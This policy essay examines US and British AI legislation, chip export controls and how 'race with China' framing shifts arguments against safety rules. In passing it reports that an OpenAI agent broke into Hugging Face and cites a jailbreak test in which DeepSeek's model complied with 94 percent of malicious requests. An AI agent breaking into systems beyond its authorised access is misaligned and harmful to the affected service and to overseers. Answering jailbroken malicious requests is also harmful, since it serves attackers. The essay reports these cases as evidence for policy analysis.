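The ten-year ban reached the Senate in June 2025. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states accepting certain federal broadband money would have to comply. He then agreed a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal within a day or so, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

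The winning arguments were about protection and timing, so opponents did not have to show that a patchwork of state laws costs little. Blackburn said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Tennessee had a particular reason to object because it had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors had also written in opposition.

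The vote count overstates opposition to pre-emption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and many of the 99 would have supported it in another form. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach a ban to the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, which cannot repeal state laws. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order directed his staff to recommend legislation overriding state laws that conflict with his AI policy, and the White House followed with a draft framework in March 2026.

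### What the states passed

California's legislature had already passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

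A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom said it showed that California could protect its communities while its AI industry thrived. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to the California law. It still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul presented it as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which is the only one of the three laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

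For the companies these laws cover, the patchwork is therefore much less varied than Thierer describes. A developer that meets the Illinois audit requirement and New York's deadline has done most of what California requires. The laws also don't cover Obernolte's two innovators. California's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary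 with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things affect a primary, so his win does not prove that Utah Republicans wanted the bill, but it suggests that opposing the White House on AI did not hurt him much.

### What investment did afterwards

California companies continued to attract large investments after SB 53, the state's AI safety law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the two rounds were among the largest private investments any company had ever received. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that a state safety law scares investors away.

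The investment figures are almost no evidence of whether SB 53 helped or did modest harm. Investors were betting on worldwide demand for AI, and much of their money pays for data centres in other states. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling in California would still have to comply, so the law gave developers no reason to move. Comparing investment between states could therefore miss a real cost. SB 53 also required little new work from the leading companies, which already published similar safety plans, and Anthropic had endorsed it. There is even less evidence from New York, because the RAISE Act does not apply until 2027.

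A better study would compare developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, before and after the law, but too few companies build frontier models for that comparison to work.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Thirteen months after the May hearing, Obernolte and Trahan were working on the same bill. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June. Its duties for frontier developers borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws and would also have lapsed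 after three years. An investor planning a data centre to last decades would have gained little certainty from such temporary rules.

In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the draft. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" and said it would protect the public without slowing innovation, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

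The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size, starting with any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish a safety framework and pass a yearly independent audit |
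| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to records and models |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one. The federal government could restrict a model on those grounds only in this way. That gives developers some predictability, but the power to halt a product at short notice also creates a new risk for their investors. Outside verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no company could know in advance what that test means. The bill gives a new official at the Commerce Department 180 days to write the detailed requirements, and Stern's results suggest that the quality of that guidance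 would matter more to investors than anything in the statute.

Section 9 bars states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the act covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. This resembles Frazier's division of labour and the Supreme Court's approach to medical devices. The garage argument has little force here, because the section overrides laws that mainly burden the largest companies and leaves in place the state rules on hiring or lending that a small firm is more likely to face.

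Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since revised her summary, and that the 19 November version would let more protective state laws stand, making the federal rule a minimum. That may win over some of the 203 lawmakers, but it gives up much of the certainty, because any state could again add its own requirements. The sponsors cannot promise investors a single rule while letting states go further, and the argument for attracting investment supports only a single rule.

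### Where the laws and bills stand

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |
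| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July 2026; neither chamber has passed it |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-August eleven AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor.

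Senators have been negotiating a stricter bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The bill has not passed either, and its sponsors will have to start again if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

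## The argument that protecting chips and models keeps the national lead

While the AI safety bills waited in Congress, the executive branch tightened export controls. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced American AI chips that go into foreign data centres, if those centres sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, and American firms will probably lose some customers because of it.

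A chip control is a safety rule only in a loose sense, because it guards against what a foreign government might do with the product rather than a fault in the product. Supporters of the five earlier arguments start with a gain at home and must then show that a rival gains less. The security argument starts with the relative lead, so a control that reduces both countries' sales still succeeds if the rival loses more. Supporters of the security argument must instead show that the rival would otherwise get the technology, that the rule prevents this, and that the rival has no good substitute.

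### How the technology reaches China

On 16 April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that Chinese companies were buying what they legally could and stealing what they could not, in remarks reproduced in Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Legal purchases had become easier in January, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

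David Feith, a former Trump official, gives the fullest account of the other routes in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his written testimony for a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent time on chips in Malaysia or even Virginia, so no chip enters China. They also copy models by distillation, sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on its answers.

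| Route | Proposed or existing measure |
|---|---|
| Buying chips | AI OVERWATCH Act: limits on exports, with review by Congress |
| Smuggling chips | Chip Security Act: technology in the chip to detect diversion |
| Renting chips abroad | Remote Access Security Act; the rule of November 2026 |
| Copying models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act; blocks by the AI companies themselves |
| Buying machines to make chips | MATCH Act: pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls |

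The next step in the argument is that a transfer shrinks the national lead. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that this step matters more for AI than for other technologies. AI helps to improve AI, he said, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). If he is right, a chip that reaches China today does more damage to the lead than the same chip would two years from now. He also compared chip exports to sales of fighter jets, which his committee already reviews.

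### Support from both parties

Mast opened a hearing on 14 January 2026 called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that the country was in a race with China but accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by treating export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks, Roll Call reported. Oren Cass, a conservative economist who testified, told members that computing power was essential and that the country should deny it to adversaries. He then said he had copied that passage word for word from the Trump administration's own plan, according to his published statement.

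A week later the committee approved Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The bill requires a licence to export chips above one performance level, bans sales to hostile countries above a higher level, and lets Congress block licences. Meeks voted for it, though he wanted it to ban the H200 outright. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that members rejected, along party lines, an amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security. Republicans would vote for general controls but not for criticism of Trump's decision. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, worried that it would turn Congress into a regulator and said that "Congress is not a good regulator".

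The same pattern appeared in the Senate in June. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, said the country could not let China "gain a technological edge" in AI (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, its senior Democrat, agreed about the danger and blamed it on Nvidia's lobbying and the president. She got Feith to endorse three bills she had sponsored with Republicans, then asked Scott to hold a committee vote on them that month. Scott responded by asking whether she yielded the rest of her time (Senate Banking Committee (2026), in *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*).

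Maria Cantwell used the language of security to argue for federal testing of the most capable models, with help from the national laboratories. Such testing is a safety rule in the full sense, and it would apply to American companies. About a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, she told a Commerce Committee hearing that some people wanted companies to certify their own models and "go fast". She would rather the country went fast on agreeing "the right security layers", which she said would protect the public and make the country more competitive (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). She did not explain how testing would make the country more competitive, and her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, spoke only about preventing attacks on banks and hospitals.

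### The case for selling chips

Opponents of the controls also appeal to the national lead. They say that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will build their software around them, and that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will lose the orders that pay for better chips. Lawfare describes the administration's theory as being that selling chips and taking 25 percent for the Treasury serves the country better than ceding the market to Chinese suppliers. Others add that the permitted chips are not the most advanced, and that the sales keep Beijing dependent on American technology (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)).

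Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Mast's committee that this was a myth. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he quotes a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that the purpose of importing technology is to catch up and perhaps take the lead. Jon Finer, who held the equivalent post under President Biden, saw no sign that China would slow its own chip-making even if it obtained more American chips (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026). Feith went further and argued that controls do not cause self-reliance, because China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable restrictions.

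Those industries show that China pursues self-reliance anyway, but controls may still speed it up, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has an obvious reason to order from Huawei. Selling American chips to China helps the American lead only if the damage to Huawei outweighs what Chinese AI firms gain from better chips. Feith told Warren that those gains also reach other markets, because Chinese cloud companies with American chips can compete with American cloud companies worldwide.

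Beijing then made the question harder to test. On 22 April Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that China had bought no H200s "as of today" (The Star's *China bought zero H200 chips ‘as of today’, says Lutnick* (2026)). He said its cloud companies wanted them, but the central government had not let them buy (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*). China is not becoming dependent on chips it turns down, so the refusal counts against the case for selling. It also means Trump's decision had not yet armed China as Meeks and Pottinger feared. Feith suggested that Beijing might be protecting Huawei or holding out for better chips.

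A customer's dependence is useful to a supplier only if the supplier might one day cut the customer off, and customers who expect that will look elsewhere. On 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Democratic senators wrote that such sudden limits would push customers towards Chinese models (Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the senators were missing that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and are easier to adapt, but he agreed that unpredictable policy made matters worse.

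### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies soon got around the rules by using larger numbers of weaker chips, and sellers evaded a limit on how fast chips could exchange data by understating the speed or making it adjustable. In September 2023 Huawei launched a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow (CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*).

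The controls have held better against large-scale production. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while American companies would make 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. Chinese engineers confirm the shortage. Pottinger quotes Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who in January put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most. Finer and Feith both treat Chinese complaints as proof that the policy works. The complaints do show that the controls hurt Chinese companies, but those companies would complain whether the controls delayed them by a month or by years.

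BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the November rule would stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third-country data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 760 of these chips, a small fraction of what a company needs to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

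The rule protects models less than chips. It formally cancels a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration never enforced, including its export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

It is too soon to measure the rule's effect, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) quoted unnamed sources who said Z.AI (Zhipu) had missed its November launch date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power.

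If Moonshot's forecast is right, the American lead would grow but not double. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the American frontier at release, and the frontier then keeps moving. With a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is 6 to 12 months behind, or 9 on average. With a release every twelve months, it is 6 to 18 months behind, or 12 on average, so the lead grows by three months. It would grow by more if the loss of computing power also made each new model weaker, which is likely.

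Some of the delay came from American companies' own decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic block distillation to protect their sales, and they had begun to slow Z.AI before the November rule existed. Chip controls and model protections also depend on each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on American capabilities without the computing power that produced them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry under pressure from both kinds of restriction. Yet Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week and said that it matched models three or four times its size.

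### Commercial satellites after 1999

The United States has tried a similar policy with satellites, and it has a longer record to examine. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed seconds after lift-off with an American communications satellite on board. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and from Hughes, another American manufacturer, reviewed the accident, and their review reached the Chinese without an export licence. Rockets and missiles share much of their technology, so members of Congress accused the companies of helping China to build better weapons. Congress followed the security argument, reasoning that a transfer had narrowed the American lead and that a rule would prevent another. It moved commercial satellites back to the State Department's list of export-controlled munitions from 15 March 1999.

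Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that American makers' average share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent before 1999 to about 50 percent afterwards. In a survey that the Commerce Department and the Air Force published in 2007, space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls.

The dispute is over how much of the fall the rule caused. The telecommunications crash began in 2000 and cut orders everywhere. In the late 1990s, American firms had built large satellite networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, which raised their share to a level they could not keep. European manufacturers merged into stronger companies, and a weak euro made their products cheap. The market was also small, and in a year with twenty orders, each satellite is worth five percentage points of market share. The companies in the 2007 survey had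 an interest in blaming the government.

The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite without controlled American parts so that customers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets. This is direct evidence of the rule's effect, because nobody would have paid to design out American components if the controls had not existed. The first of these satellites flew in 2005, but only a small number were launched, so they explain little of a fall from 83 to 50 percent. The line ended in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of the parts.

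The customers that American satellite makers lost went mostly to Europe, not to China. The munitions rules applied to every foreign buyer, so a company needed State Department approval to sell a satellite to an ally or even to hold detailed technical talks with one. China kept improving its rockets and sold its own satellites to Nigeria and Venezuela, launching them in 2007 and 2008. The American lead over China in building satellites remained large, but nobody can say how much the rules added to it. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could come off the munitions list without harming security. Congress agreed, and the change took effect in November 2014. Satellite exports to China remained banned.

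The closest parallel for AI chips is the new licence requirement for buyers in Malaysia, Brazil and the three other countries. A Brazilian company that wanted satellites in 2003 could go to France. A Brazilian company that wants AI chips in 2026 has no comparable alternative to Nvidia and AMD, because Huawei makes too few, so American firms risk less for now. Their risk will grow as Chinese output does. Feith and Mast both want faster exports to allies alongside the controls on China, which suggests that the sponsors of the current bills have learned from the satellite case.

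### Harms that chip controls do not prevent

Export controls don't protect Americans from harm caused by American products. Feith presented this to the Senate as an advantage, saying that export controls were not inconsistent with "light-touch regulation at home." A legislator can therefore accept the security argument and still oppose every safety rule for American developers. The Hugging Face break-in shows the limits of export controls, since the agent was American and no chip had been sent anywhere it shouldn't have been.

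Warren's opening statement covered both chips and harms at home, but she gave separate evidence and remedies for each. On harms at home, she spoke of electricity bills, AI companies' debts and lost jobs, and proposed taxing AI to pay for education and apprenticeships. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had made a related complaint in January to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. She supported the goals of the administration's AI plan but said it "only minimally addresses the risks of AI", citing sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent (Tech Policy Press's transcript).

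Some measures serve both safety and the national lead. A company that guards its model weights well makes them harder for foreign spies and criminals to steal. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is useful whether that person is a foreign agent or a lone American. The two goals no longer overlap when the harm is unfair treatment, bad advice or an accident that involves no enemy.

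### The institutes that stopped using the word "safety"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and each renamed it in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change".

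He was mostly right. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and its remit no longer included bias. But it kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced AI, a danger that can arise without a hostile state. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It also kept studying how chatbots persuade and influence people.

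The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that regulation and censorship had been imposed under the guise of national security. Wired had reported in March that the institute's new instructions to outside researchers no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness. The centre still tested American models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new duties included assessing rival countries' AI systems and resisting foreign rules it considered burdensome to American firms.

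The centre's report on DeepSeek, published in September 2025, presented ordinary safety testing as a comparison with a rival. When testers used a common trick to get models to answer plainly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is also useful to American customers, but the report was about China. At the January hearing, Jay Obernolte praised it as an assessment of national security and said that his coming bill would give the centre a basis in law.

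### The bill that British ministers postponed

In Britain, the institute's powers mattered more than its name. It tested AI companies' models under agreements that were not legally binding. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, and that November Kyle said a bill would make the agreements binding. In February 2025, ten days after the renaming, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to avoid getting out of step with the Trump administration.

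Members of both Houses kept asking for legislation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had already brought a bill to create an AI authority, which the Lords debated on 22 March 2024. Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the Conservative government, replied that legislating too soon could stifle innovation. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, less than three weeks after Kyle's announcement, and by then Labour ministers were in office and would not support it. When Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators in the sectors where people use it.

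Some parliamentarians had by then begun to argue for the bill on security grounds. That same week Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was among more than 100 parliamentarians who called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and he compared the development of superintelligent AI to the arrival of nuclear weapons. British and allied companies could create the danger he described as easily as hostile ones, so his case did not depend on Britain's lead over other countries. The institute can examine British and allied companies' models only if the companies agree.

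## How naming a rival changes the argument

Des Browne could ask for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems without saying which country was ahead. American legislators who discuss AI usually name China sooner or later, and this changes the test a safety rule has to pass. Adversary framing presents a policy question as a contest with a hostile country, so that listeners judge each option by its effect on who leads. A speaker can use this framing in good faith. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition with China was real, but that speakers used it to "unlock" other policies, such as pre-emption of state laws and faster building of infrastructure. He said Congress ought to judge those policies on their merits.

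### How the burden of proof moves

The framing changes the argument in four steps, which a practised speaker can take in a sentence or two.

When legislators name a rival, competitiveness comes to mean a lead over that rival. When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as Abiri quotes him. By that standard, a rule that enlarged the American and Chinese markets equally would do nothing for American competitiveness.

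Naming a rival makes delay the main concern. In June 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the country could lose the race to China if it created an "FDA for AI", according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*. A company can weigh the price of an approval process against the sales it brings, but in a race the delay matters more than the price.

Next, the speaker assumes that the rival will not slow its own developers. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and he added "(Obviously not.)" The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because if both countries slowed their developers by a month, the lead would not change. Yet speakers seldom support this claim about Chinese policy with evidence.

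Once a rival has been named, the advocate of a rule has to prove that it will cause no delay, while an opponent needs only to suggest that it might. Dusty Johnson suggested this in June 2025 when he asked whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could inhibit speed. The advocate usually loses, because nobody can prove that a rule which does not yet exist will cause no delay.

### A model of lead and delay

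A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a rule could pass this test. Suppose a safety rule delays the home country's developers by *d* months and cuts the chance of a serious accident by *q*. An accident would set the home country back by *s* months, because customers leave or the government halts work. It would also set the rival back, by a share *r* of that loss. On average the rule saves the home country *q* × *s* months. It also saves the rival *r* × *q* × *s* months, since the rival escapes the same accident. The rule improves the lead only if

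*q* × *s* × (1 − *r*) > *d*

Let the rule cost one month and cut the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, and let an accident cost twelve months.

| Rival's share of the setback (*r*) | Lead saved (months) | Delay (months) | Change in lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the rival gains) | 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The rule reduces the country's lead if an accident would cause the rival more than a sixth of the setback. If an accident would hurt both countries equally, preventing it adds nothing to the lead, however severe the accident. Even a rule certain to prevent a worldwide catastrophe would fail this test if it delayed the country by a single day. A legislator who agrees to judge safety rules only by their effect on the lead therefore gives up the strongest reason for having them, which is to prevent such catastrophes.

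The result also depends on guesses, and a cut of 10 percentage points in the chance of an accident is a generous one. If the rule cut the chance by only one point, an accident would have to cause a delay of more than 100 months to justify the rule's one-month delay, even if the accident did not harm the rival.

The delay is also easy to overstate. A developer that waits a month to release a model can spend that month training the next one, so its research may slow by only a week. A week's delay passes the test even if the rival's setback is halved, because 0.6 months is more than 0.25. Speakers who warn of delay rarely say whether they mean product releases or research.

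### The five arguments in a race

According to the trust argument, safety rules increase sales, but the model does not include sales. Extra sales add to a country's lead only if the revenue pays for computing power or staff that speed up research, and if the rival's firms cannot win the same customers by passing the same tests. Most versions of the argument fail to meet these conditions.

When a legislator names a rival, the argument that safety rules prevent damaging accidents holds up best. After the 737 MAX crashes, Airbus delivered more aircraft than ever, so preventing them would have spared Boeing a setback and denied its rival a gain. The argument that an accident would provoke a harsh law can also hold up, since an American law would bind American developers most heavily. But both arguments weaken as the accident gets larger, because rivals may be set back too. Fukushima led Germany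 to close its own reactors, and an AI disaster on that scale might halt work in every country. A legislator who wants to win a debate about the lead should therefore describe a failure that would damage only American companies.

If the strong Porter hypothesis were true, the delay would eventually turn into a gain and every well-designed rule would pass. Few studies of pollution rules found such a gain. In Quebec it took three or four years to appear, which is too late for a country whose lead is measured in months.

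Regulating first helps against a rival only if the rival copies the rule. A Brazilian law modelled on an American one would slow Brazilian developers but not Chinese ones.

A single national rule causes less delay than fifty different state laws, but more than a ban on state laws with no national rule to replace them. If only the lead over the rival matters, the argument for regulatory certainty favours the ban.

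Export controls slow the rival's developers instead of the home country's, so legislators can pass them without pointing to an accident they would prevent. This may be one reason a committee that agreed on little else approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.

### From the first AI hearing to Speaker Johnson

Sen. Ted Cruz chaired the first congressional hearing on AI in the autumn of 2016. According to the text published by his office, he warned that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could have implications for national security. (Roll Call quotes him as saying "grave" implications.) He concluded that Congress should begin to learn about the technology. At that stage, he cited rivals as a reason to pay attention, and China was only the first of several.

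When Sam Altman of OpenAI first testified, on 16 May 2023, the senators mostly asked about harm. Richard Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He then said that companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before release, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman proposed a licensing agency, American or global, that could "take that license away", and warned that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi's blog commentary on Altman's return to the Senate two years later, quotes both remarks.

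That second hearing, on 8 May 2025, was titled "Winning the AI Race". According to Coconote, which publishes machine-made transcripts, Altman was asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America followed the EU into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. He answered that it would be disastrous. The questioner had already judged the rule by its effect on the race and described it as heavy-handed, so it would have been hard to answer any other way. Altman still accepted some rules. Abiri quotes him as wanting "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which is the fourth step of the framing stated as a friendly condition.

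Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was now in power. The blog's main guess was similar, that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. These explanations are plausible, but the competition had changed too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best, and a month's delay matters more when the lead is only a few months. This did not reduce the dangers Altman had described in 2023, but he was now being asked about the harm that delay could do.

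Cruz said more bluntly after the hearing that losing to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

By September 2026 Altman had moved partway back toward his earlier position. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". The scheme is voluntary and may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A company can walk away from a voluntary review but not from a licence, which matters to its investors but does not change the length of the wait. If a company can tolerate 30 days of government testing when it agrees to it, opponents of a compulsory review need an objection other than the delay.

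On 15 September, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) has the full remarks.

Johnson's reasoning has two gaps. First, he argued against a delay of months or years, but the bipartisan bill with the most attention at the time, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, did not propose a moratorium. It required safety plans, incident reports and audits, which might have delayed companies by days or weeks. Second, if slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress or the companies made the decision. A voluntary pause might even hurt a careful company more than a mandatory one, because its American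 competitors could carry on.

China was only one of the reasons for inaction that day. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to a crowded timetable, and Cruz doubted that the parties could agree on a bill. Nobody can say how many members would have supported action if the Speaker had not mentioned China. Some Republicans had already begun to tire of talk of winning the race. In January, Blake Moore of Utah told a House hearing that such talk was now commonplace, and he worried that members kept repeating it without a strategy.

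### Whether race language changes minds

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws cited China constantly, and the Senate still removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

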